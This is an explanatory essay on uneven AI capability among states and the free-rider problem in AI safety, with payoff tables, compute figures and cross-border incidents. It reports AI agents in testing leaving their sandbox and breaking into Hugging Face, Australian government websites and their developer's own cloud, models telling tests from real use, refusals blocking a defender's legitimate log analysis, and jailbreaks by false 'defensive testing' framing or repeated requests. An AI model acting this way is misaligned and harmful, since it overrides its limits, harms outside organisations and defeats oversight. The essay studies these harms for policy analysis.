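# Uneven AI capability among states and the free-rider problem in AI safety

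## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that these systems have users in nearly 150 countries, while the two countries largely control the infrastructure.

AI safety is the work of making AI systems less likely to do serious harm. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, block misuse and study how to keep it under human control. This work takes money and time, and a government can require it, fund it or do neither. But the harm from an unsafe system may fall on people far from the country that made that choice. Many writers on AI policy conclude that no country can make itself safe alone, and that each has a reason to leave the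 work and expense to others.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Harm from unsafe AI crosses borders.
2. No state can fully shield itself from that harm.
3. Only a few states can build the riskiest systems.
4. Safety costs the state that pays for it and benefits the rest.
5. No authority can make states pay.

Conclusion: states provide less safety than they would all prefer, and each state's safety depends on the others.

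The two halves of the conclusion rest on different premises. Premises 1 and 2, that harm crosses borders and that defences let some of it through, are enough to show that states depend on each other, regardless of who pays for what. The claim that states provide too little safety also needs premises 4 and 5. Neither half needs premise 3, which distinguishes source states, where companies or agencies build, release or operate a risky system, from receiving states, which bear the harm. A state can be both.

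### Two states and a table of losses

Premise 4 is incomplete. People often pay for things that also benefit others, because they benefit enough themselves. An example with invented numbers shows what else has to be true.

In a simple example, two equal states, A and B, each have an AI industry. Unless a state imposes precautions, its industry causes an expected $4 billion of damage a year at home and another $4 billion in the other state. (Expected damage is the size of an accident times its probability, so a 1 percent yearly chance of a $400 billion accident comes to $4 billion a year.) Precautions cost the state $6 billion a year and prevent all the damage its industry would do in both states. The table gives each state's yearly loss in billions of dollars.

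| | B pays for precautions | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for precautions** | A loses 6, B loses 6 | A loses 10, B loses 4 |
| **A does not pay** | A loses 4, B loses 10 | A loses 8, B loses 8 |

The 10 in the top right is the $6 billion A pays plus the $4 billion of damage B still causes A. If B pays, A loses 6 by paying and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A loses 10 by paying and 8 by refusing. A saves 2 by refusing in either case. B faces the same choice, so both refuse and each loses 8.

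That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. A state that switched to paying would lose 10 instead of 8. Yet both would prefer the top-left outcome, where each loses 6. This is a collective-action problem, in which parties acting in their own interest all end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. Game theorists call this particular pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

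The free-rider problem arises from a spillover, or "externality" in economics, which is a cost or benefit that one state's conduct causes in another and that the first state does not have to take into account. State A's precautions cost $6 billion and are worth $8 billion to the two states together, so they are jointly worthwhile. But A receives only half of that benefit, $4 billion, which is less than the precautions cost.

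In general, let *h* be the damage that precautions prevent at home, *s* the damage they prevent abroad, and *c* their cost. A state pays without any prompting if *h* is greater than *c*. The two states together gain if *h* + *s* is greater than *c*. The trap exists only in between:

*h* < *c* < *h* + *s*

In the example, precautions cost a state 6 and prevent damage of 4 at home and 8 in total, so each state has an incentive to free-ride. If the cost fell to 3, each state would pay out of self-interest, even though the spillover would be as large as before. The same would happen if the cost stayed at 6 but the damage at home rose to 7. This limits the argument, because a government convinced that its own laboratories might cause a catastrophe on its own soil has a strong reason to pay for precautions whatever its neighbours do.

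The free-rider problem worsens as more states are exposed to the risk. Suppose ten states, including A, each stand to lose $4 billion from A's industry. Precautions that prevent these losses are worth $40 billion to the world but only $4 billion to A, so if A considers only its own interests, it will reject any that cost between $4 billion and $40 billion.

The safety that A's precautions create is a public good, in the economist's sense: A has no way to keep B from enjoying it, and B's enjoyment does not use it up. Free-riding is enjoying a public good while leaving the cost of providing it to others. In the table it happens in the bottom left, where A loses only 4 because B has paid. In the equilibrium nobody gets a free ride, since both states are waiting for one and neither has paid for anything. (Public goods come in several types, and the result changes with the type.)

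### Dependence, free-riding and racing

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that can be true or false separately: that states depend on each other, that they free-ride, and that they race.

One state depends on another when the other's choice changes its outcome, which can happen without free-riding. In the table, A is better off by 4 whenever B pays for precautions, whatever A does. If precautions cost 3, both states willingly pay and neither free-rides, but A would still be 4 worse off if B stopped. Dependence can also be one-way. If only A has an AI industry, A's choice determines whether B suffers $4 billion of damage or none, and B has no precautions of its own to skimp on.

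Free-riding adds a motive, because the state wants the safety but would prefer that another state provide it. It isn't hostile to that state and welcomes its efforts.

A state in a race skimps on safety to get ahead of a rival or because it fears falling behind. The table doesn't include any benefit from being ahead. If that benefit is added and is large enough, a state may skip even precautions that would otherwise be worth taking for their domestic benefits alone.

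In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI risks, Grey and Segerie (2025) do separate the motive to race from the motive to free-ride. They treat racing as competitive pressure that undermines safety directly, and collective-action problems as failures of cooperation that often grow out of that pressure. But the two motives are hard to separate even in their own example of free-riding among countries. Each country gains when others restrict dangerous AI but prefers to keep its own "development advantages", and a racing state also seeks an advantage over others.

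### Who has made the argument

The comparison with climate change comes from Juvshik, a philosopher of technology, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*. In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology executives called on laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Soon afterwards Juvshik argued that good intentions would not bring about such a pause. Everyone in a city gains from a subway, but each resident does best by riding while others pay, and if everyone reasons that way, no subway is built. Climate policy has the same problem. The Paris Agreement is voluntary and the United Nations cannot enforce it, so if the European Union and China cut their emissions, the United States and India could benefit and go on emitting. AI risks, like greenhouse gases, cross borders. If the United States regulated AI research,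 China and Japan could "ride free" and continue their own programmes. Juvshik concludes that only enforceable rules, and eventually global ones, would work.

This states premises 1, 4 and 5 clearly, but it has two problems. First, Juvshik describes AI itself as the public good, which it isn't, because a supplier can cut a customer off. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the dangers for countries that rely on American or Chinese systems: the supplier state could degrade the service or end it. Safety from AI harm is the better candidate, since a state that makes its own systems less dangerous to the world cannot limit the benefit to its friends. Second, in the example of China and Japan, a country that presses on while the United States holds back avoids the burden of safety measures, but it also gains ground. Juvshik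 mentions the motive of gaining ground when describing companies that want to get ahead in an AI "arms race", but treats it as free-riding.

The best-known support for Premise 2 comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They argue that AI systems could already help to invent dangerous chemicals and find weaknesses in software, which malicious people could exploit anywhere, and that accidents with more capable systems could have global consequences. Because people can use AI products from across a border, and the effects of misuse and accidents also cross borders, national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it.

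Suppose a state forbids its companies to release any model that can break into hospital computers. Even if every company obeys, the state's hospitals may be hardly any safer, because criminals in the state can still use foreign models over the internet, and criminals abroad can use them to attack the same hospitals.

This changes the figures in the table, which assumed that A's $6 billion always bought $4 billion of safety at home. If A loses half of that safety because its people turn to B's systems, acting alone costs it $12 billion (6 for precautions, 2 for the lost safety, 4 from B's industry), compared with $8 billion for doing nothing. The extra cost of acting alone doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion. So the less a state's own rules protect it, the less reason it has to adopt them by itself. Ho and colleagues hedge the claim with "suggests" and "may", and they don't measure how much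 protection is lost. They also raise the worry that the geopolitical benefits of AI will discourage states from regulating it, but they rightly treat this as a separate point.

On premise 5, states differ from companies because nobody can impose approval rules or liability on them. Drug companies compete fiercely and lose money with every month of delay, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to strict approval rules, heavy liability for harm and buyers who prefer proven medicines. States can sign agreements, but as they point out, a state may sign one and carry on through a classified programme or a private company. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across the major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they add that the great powers may share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

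### How uneven capability is

Premise 3 is the easiest of the five to check against figures. The capability gap between two states is how far one's best AI systems, and the means to build them, are ahead of the other's. The simplest of those means to count is computing power ("compute"). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from a research group that tracks the industry, reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising. It reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

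China's share is also the least certain figure, because some of its chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI's estimates of the smuggled total through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute China had. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign machines that Chinese companies rent over the internet, and puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's total. That is somewhat more than 10 percent, but it doesn't change the overall picture.

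The Chinese company Huawei runs an AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that it has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, nearly all of a type that does three-quarters of the work of an H100. They based this on Huawei's chip sales and on how much power the buildings could use, which they worked out from the cooling units visible in satellite images. The total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed closely, only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.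 A country can spread its computing over many sites, but Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported in August that China has only three of the 60 largest.

Other countries are much further behind. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the European Union's share of world compute at 5 percent. In their data, which cover only part of the world's machines, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. Cost is a large part of the reason. By their projections, the price of a leading training run (the computation that produces a new model) rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, when the computer cluster needed to run it would cost more than $20 billion. They think no mid-sized economy can sustain that spending alone, though a group of them could.

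The gap between the two leaders looks much smaller in the number of models than in chips. American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, double China's total the year before, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI Index. The same index found that private AI investment was 23 times as high in the United States as in China. On performance, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model, from Anthropic, only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Both countries have released stronger models since, so the 2.7 percent figure is already out of date.

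The American lead is therefore enormous by some measures and slight by others. Premise 3 requires only that few states can build the riskiest systems, and at the frontier there are two.

Which systems count as "the riskiest" changes over time, however. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four, which many governments and companies could afford. If a model at today's level is already dangerous enough to worry about, the number of states it could come from will grow every year, even if the frontier stays in two countries.

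## Evidence that harm from AI crosses borders

Premise 1 of the free-rider argument is that harm from unsafe AI crosses borders. The argument requires harm that the source state could have reduced by paying for safety, but that fell on people in another state. Showing that AI has effects abroad is not enough, since that is trivially true of any software distributed over the internet. A case therefore counts as a cross-border spillover only if it meets three conditions.

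1. Someone built, released or operated the AI system in one state.
2. The harm fell in another state.
3. Better safety at the source would have reduced the harm.

The last condition excludes many cases that look relevant. A swindler who uses an AI translator to write to pensioners in another country does cross-border harm with an AI system. But the company behind the translator could hardly have prevented it, and no AI safety spending by that company's government would have helped the pensioners. The condition about where the harm fell excludes more cases, including the best-known AI accident of 2026.

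### Accidents during testing

According to a California lawsuit described by Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, OpenAI models left a test environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By the state's account, hundreds of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took part over about two and a half days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

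Better safety at OpenAI would very probably have prevented this or cut it short. Axios, drawing on a technical report in which OpenAI reviewed its own mistakes, reports that a team inside the company had seen agents reach the internet without permission around the end of May. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, and they decided the test could continue. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It has since tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", which is a small example of premise 4, that whoever provides safety gives something up to do so.

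The accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If California is right, OpenAI had even more room to improve.

OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face, but nobody has yet shown that the harm reached beyond the United States. Both companies have their headquarters there, OpenAI in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York. Some of the harm may have fallen abroad, since Hugging Face has users all over the world and in July was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services, but gave no locations for them.

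OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, versions of its Claude model entered the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic acknowledged that more careful checks beforehand and live monitoring could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, so better safety at the source could have helped here too. But Anthropic did not name the organisations or their countries, so the case can't be counted as cross-border.

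Meta has reported similar incidents with its own models, according to Axios. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission has asked both companies whether their models hit any organisations in the European Union, and was still assessing the replies in early December.

The clearest cross-border accident took place in June, before the Hugging Face incident, but became public only in September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the company's models accessing Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. One of these was a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The models obtained both public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. CNA's *Australia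 says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

This case meets all three conditions. An American company built and ran the models, and the Australian government suffered the harm. OpenAI has responded with stronger safeguards, which implies that the earlier ones were too weak. It also had a warning around the end of May, when its staff saw agents reach the internet without permission. If the same weakness lay behind both events, a prompt response could have spared Australia the June breach.

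The harm was modest, however, and far below the billions of dollars in the two-state example. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network. The delay they describe is more troubling. Albanese said that Australian officials did not hear of the breaches until almost three months afterwards. OpenAI learned of them only after the Hugging Face incident in July, so at first nobody knew of the harm. After OpenAI found out, and until it told Australia, the receiving state could do nothing about harm that people in the source state already knew about.

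Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state's complaint lists incidents at RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby language, at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, and at a German site called DseWiki. OpenAI has warned dozens more organisations about intrusions by its agents. According to the state, the agents in some cases accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

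| Who was affected | Country | Cross-border spillover? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | United States | No, on the evidence so far |
| RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation | United States | No, unless users abroad suffered harm |
| Australian government websites | Australia | Yes |
| DseWiki | Germany | Yes, if California's allegation is right and the site suffered harm |
| Dozens of organisations that OpenAI warned | Unknown | Unknown |
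| Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the victims are in the two rows that don't list a country. These accidents would be an almost entirely domestic problem if those victims were a few dozen American companies, but they would strongly support premise 1 if the victims were a few dozen spread over twenty countries.

The accidents also did a lot of damage at home. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. In the notation of the two-state example, *h*, the damage that precautions prevent at home, was well above zero. OpenAI has since paused some of its work on models and delayed a release while it re-examines its safety practices. It had strong reasons of its own to do so, regardless of what it owed Australia. A company's losses are not the same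 as its country's, but the example shows that a source can have selfish reasons to prevent accidents that also hurt foreigners.

### Cyberattacks by people who use AI

When someone misuses AI in an attack, the company that built the model, the computer running it and the attacker may each be in a different country. For this test, a source state is any state where someone built, released or operated the AI system, so there may be more than one. The relevant source states are those that could have reduced the harm by making the system safer.

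In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 organisations around the world, succeeding in a few cases. The hackers got Claude to do the work by presenting it as defensive security testing.

The attack came from China, but it used an American AI system. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, could have made the campaign more difficult by making its model harder to deceive or monitoring customers' accounts more closely. The case is therefore an AI spillover from the United States, as well as an attack from China, for every target in another country, but it isn't an AI spillover from abroad for American targets, because the weak safeguard and the harm were in the same country even though the attackers were foreign. Anthropic described the targets as global without naming them, so some were almost certainly outside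 the United States, but the number is unknown.

It is also uncertain how much harm better safeguards would have prevented. A state-backed group could have switched to another company's model or used more human hackers. If Anthropic's safeguards had stopped ten break-ins and the group had then carried out eight of them by other means, the safeguards would have prevented two. The easier it is to switch models, the less harm any single source state can prevent.

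On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in reports of AI-assisted attacks since September, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the centre saw nothing new in the methods. Ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the attacks.

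Figures from Japan suggest how large the rise may be. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

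It is unclear how much of this increase is due to AI. At the spring rate, Japan would have had at most about 105 reports in 16 days, which leaves roughly 725 of the 830 unexplained. AI could account for all of those or only a fraction. Many of the breaches are suspected to involve AI, but suspicion doesn't establish how many did. The number of reports may also overstate the number of attacks. When criminals break into one company that stores data for many others, each of its customers may file a report, so a single attack can produce dozens. The British centre provides better evidence of AI's role because it describes how attackers use AI, but it doesn't estimate what share of attacks would not have happened without it.

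Tracing the attacks to a source state is harder still. An investigator has to establish that the attacker used AI, then which model, and then who built or ran it. This can be hard even for a skilled victim. In the Hugging Face incident, the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible. But when it published its account on July 16, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI identified the model five days later.

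A company that runs its own model can check its records for misuse and report it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no such records. The attackers the British centre described used open models or resold access, which makes their activity especially hard to trace. So the British, Japanese and American warnings are good evidence that AI is helping attackers in many countries, but they don't show how much of the harm came from each source state, and the free-rider argument depends on that information.

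Much of the evidence about misuse also comes from the companies that sell the models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February. More than 100 experts helped to produce the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It found growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in real cyberattacks, citing security analyses by AI companies. Each company sees only what people do with its own models.

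The Hugging Face case also suggests that better safety at the source does not always reduce harm. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests, because the records of a real attack look much like an attempt to carry one out. The company, which is American, had been attacked by American models, and it recovered with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Benefits from AI can therefore cross borders as well as harms, and safeguards meant to stop attackers may also hamper defenders in other countries.

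### Sexualised images made with Grok

Image generation is a clearer case of misuse because the source is easy to identify. In January 2026, governments in many countries objected to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X were asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images without their consent. Grok published many of the results on X, where strangers and the victims could see them.

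An American company had built and operated the system, and the people in the pictures lived all over the world. The company could also have prevented much of the harm. In the middle of January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. If a company can introduce such a restriction within weeks of a public outcry, it could have introduced it before releasing the feature. (Some governments had meanwhile blocked Grok.)

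The person who typed the request often lived in the same country as the victim. Suppose a man in Manchester makes a degrading picture of a colleague in the same city. The offence takes place entirely within Britain, and a British court can deal with him. But a decision in the United States made the offence easy, and a different decision there would have prevented it. When Chinese hackers use Claude against an American company, by contrast, the crime crosses a border, but the failure of AI safety occurs in the victim's own country.

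The Grok case also resembles the example of the ten states that all stand to lose from one state's industry. One company's choice affected people in dozens of countries at about the same time, without an attacker having to target each one. But even in this case, the American public was exposed to the same harm, so the United States had a domestic reason to act.

The number of victims in each country is much less certain than the existence of the harm. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-generated intimate images, along with scams, fraud and blackmail, were generally well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are was limited. Estimating how much harm crosses borders would require that data broken down by country.

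### What the incident records leave out

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, but no public incident database appears to list the source state and the receiving state separately, which is necessary for counting cross-border cases. A single label such as "Australia" could mean that an Australian company caused the harm, that Australians suffered it, or both. The AI Incident Database, a well-known collection built largely from news reports, names the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and the people harmed, so a researcher with enough time could look up where each of them is based.

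As a result, nobody knows what share of the harm falls outside the source state. That share would be the most useful figure, because the source state has less reason of its own to pay for safety when more of the harm falls abroad. Nobody knows whether the share is rising either, or which countries receive far more harm than they cause.

Better labels would help only with the incidents that people report. Anthropic's models entered three organisations. Two of them had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The recorded cases are therefore a minimum, and not a fair sample. A country whose companies search their records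 and publish what they find will look more dangerous than one whose companies keep quiet. Much of the evidence on accidents concerns American companies, which may partly reflect how much they disclose.

### Harm that has not happened yet

The documented cases are mostly limited in scale and involve stolen data, intrusions into computer systems and abusive images. Writers who worry about AI harm crossing borders usually have much larger harms in mind, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI systems. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish risks that have already led to documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe.

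In experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. A foreign government could use such content to influence another country's voters, but these experiments don't show how many people have changed their minds outside them, or where.

An engineered pandemic would almost certainly cross borders, as infectious diseases do, but it is unclear how much AI adds to the danger. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not show that the models would give such help. A novice with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and if those are the real obstacles, making models safer would do little to prevent an attack.

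Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion and that unsafe AI models raise its yearly probability from 0.10 to 0.15 percent. The added 0.05 percentage points of risk create an expected loss of $5 billion a year. If the state the models come from would suffer a quarter of the damage, in line with its share of the world's economy, its expected loss is $1.25 billion and the rest of the world's is $3.75 billion. If a precaution that removes the added risk costs $3 billion a year, it is worth buying for the world as a whole, but a source state that counts only its own losses will refuse to pay for it.

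| Added yearly risk, in percentage points | Expected loss to the world | Expected loss to the source state | Is a $3 billion precaution worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $0.5 billion | $0.125 billion | For nobody |
| 0.05 | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | For the world, but not for the source state alone |
| 0.5 | $50 billion | $12.5 billion | For the source state alone |

As in the two-state example, only the middle row is a free-rider problem. Nobody can measure the added risk precisely enough to say which row describes the world. We can therefore be much more confident that harm from a pandemic would cross borders than that states will do too little to prevent it. If the risk is in fact very high and a government still does nothing, the reason might be a race with a rival or a failure to believe the evidence, but not free-riding.

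Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. It is uncertain whether this will happen at all. If it did, the harm could reach any country whose computers are connected to the internet. Better safety at the source would almost by definition reduce the risk, because the purpose of safety work is to keep systems under control.

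The 2026 accidents offer limited evidence on that question. When OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, it meant loss of control in a weaker sense. Hugging Face detected the intruder, removed it and rebuilt the affected machines. According to OpenAI, the models were trying to pass a test of hacking ability, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing a goal of their own. Still, the incidents removed one reason for doubt, because AI agents have now gone where their developers did not want them to go. In the Australian case, they entered a foreign government's systems without any human attacker directing them. More capable agents with worse aims could do the same and be harder to stop.

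Tests before release may not provide enough warning. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They call the broader difficulty an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave its people exposed. A receiving state is in a worse position than a source state because foreign companies hold much of the evidence. Australia waited nearly three months to learn about harm that had happened on its own systems, and it would have even less chance of learning about a dangerous ability that a foreign company had found in an unreleased model.

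## How AI models spread between countries with different safety standards

A country that lags in AI capability can still be exposed to the risks of frontier models built elsewhere. Training a leading model takes a computer cluster worth billions of dollars, but running a finished model takes far less, and copying one costs almost nothing. Models, or the abilities they contain, leave the source state through remote access, published weights, distillation and theft. These routes differ in how much control the source state keeps and how much a receiving state can see.

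### Four routes out of the source state

With remote access, the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, repair its safeguards when somebody finds a way around them, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The source state's government can also step in, before or after release, by giving orders to a company on its territory. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models should be released, because of safety and security concerns.

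A government can see little of how its residents use a foreign AI service. It can tell that they connect to the service and can block it, as some governments did with Grok, but the requests and answers are in the developer's records abroad. For example, a police officer in Lagos who wants to know what a suspect asked a chatbot may have to ask a company in San Francisco.

A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes this loss as permanent. Anyone who downloads the weights can strip out the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it only restrains people who worry about being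 sued. The source state can forbid publication, but it can't recall a model once the weights are out.

Open models are often released with weak safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which does not, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

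Open weights let a receiving state download a model and test it without the developer's permission. But the state can't see who else is running the model, or for what purpose.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing access to the stronger model's weights. The stronger model's developer can look for suspicious patterns of requests and close the accounts behind them, but it can't control answers the company has already collected. The new model may also lack the stronger model's safeguards. A model trained on a million good answers to programming problems learns to program, but whether it refuses to write malicious software depends on its other training. To the state that receives it, the new model looks like an ordinary one from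 the company that did the distilling.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In July talks, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

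American companies could extend their lead by policing their customers more closely if the American official is right, but they would gain little time if Chinese developers' progress comes mostly from their own research. All of these sources are either anonymous or party to the dispute, and a model's test scores don't show how its developer trained it.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the complete model, possibly before its release and with abilities that the developer considered too dangerous to offer the public. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. Good security can prevent a theft, but once the weights are stolen, the source state has no more control over them than if the developer had published them. A thief working for a government would have strong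 reasons to keep the theft secret, so other states might learn of it only when somebody used the model against them.

There is little public evidence about the spread of models through theft. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. That leak was much easier than breaking into a company that guards its weights, because Meta was already sharing the model. However, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own cloud infrastructure, which suggests that a leading developer's defences can have serious gaps.

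### How long a lead lasts

Published weights are the easiest route to measure because the model and its release date are public. The lag is the time between a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. The best open model on December 3, 2026, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November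 4.

This figure depends on the day of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The strongest open models therefore come from China, and American ones are about three months further behind.

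Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of findings on the subject.

For cross-border harm, hacking ability matters more than general ability. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into. One of these networks requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on the networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model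 for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added a result from three new, better-defended networks.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
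|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
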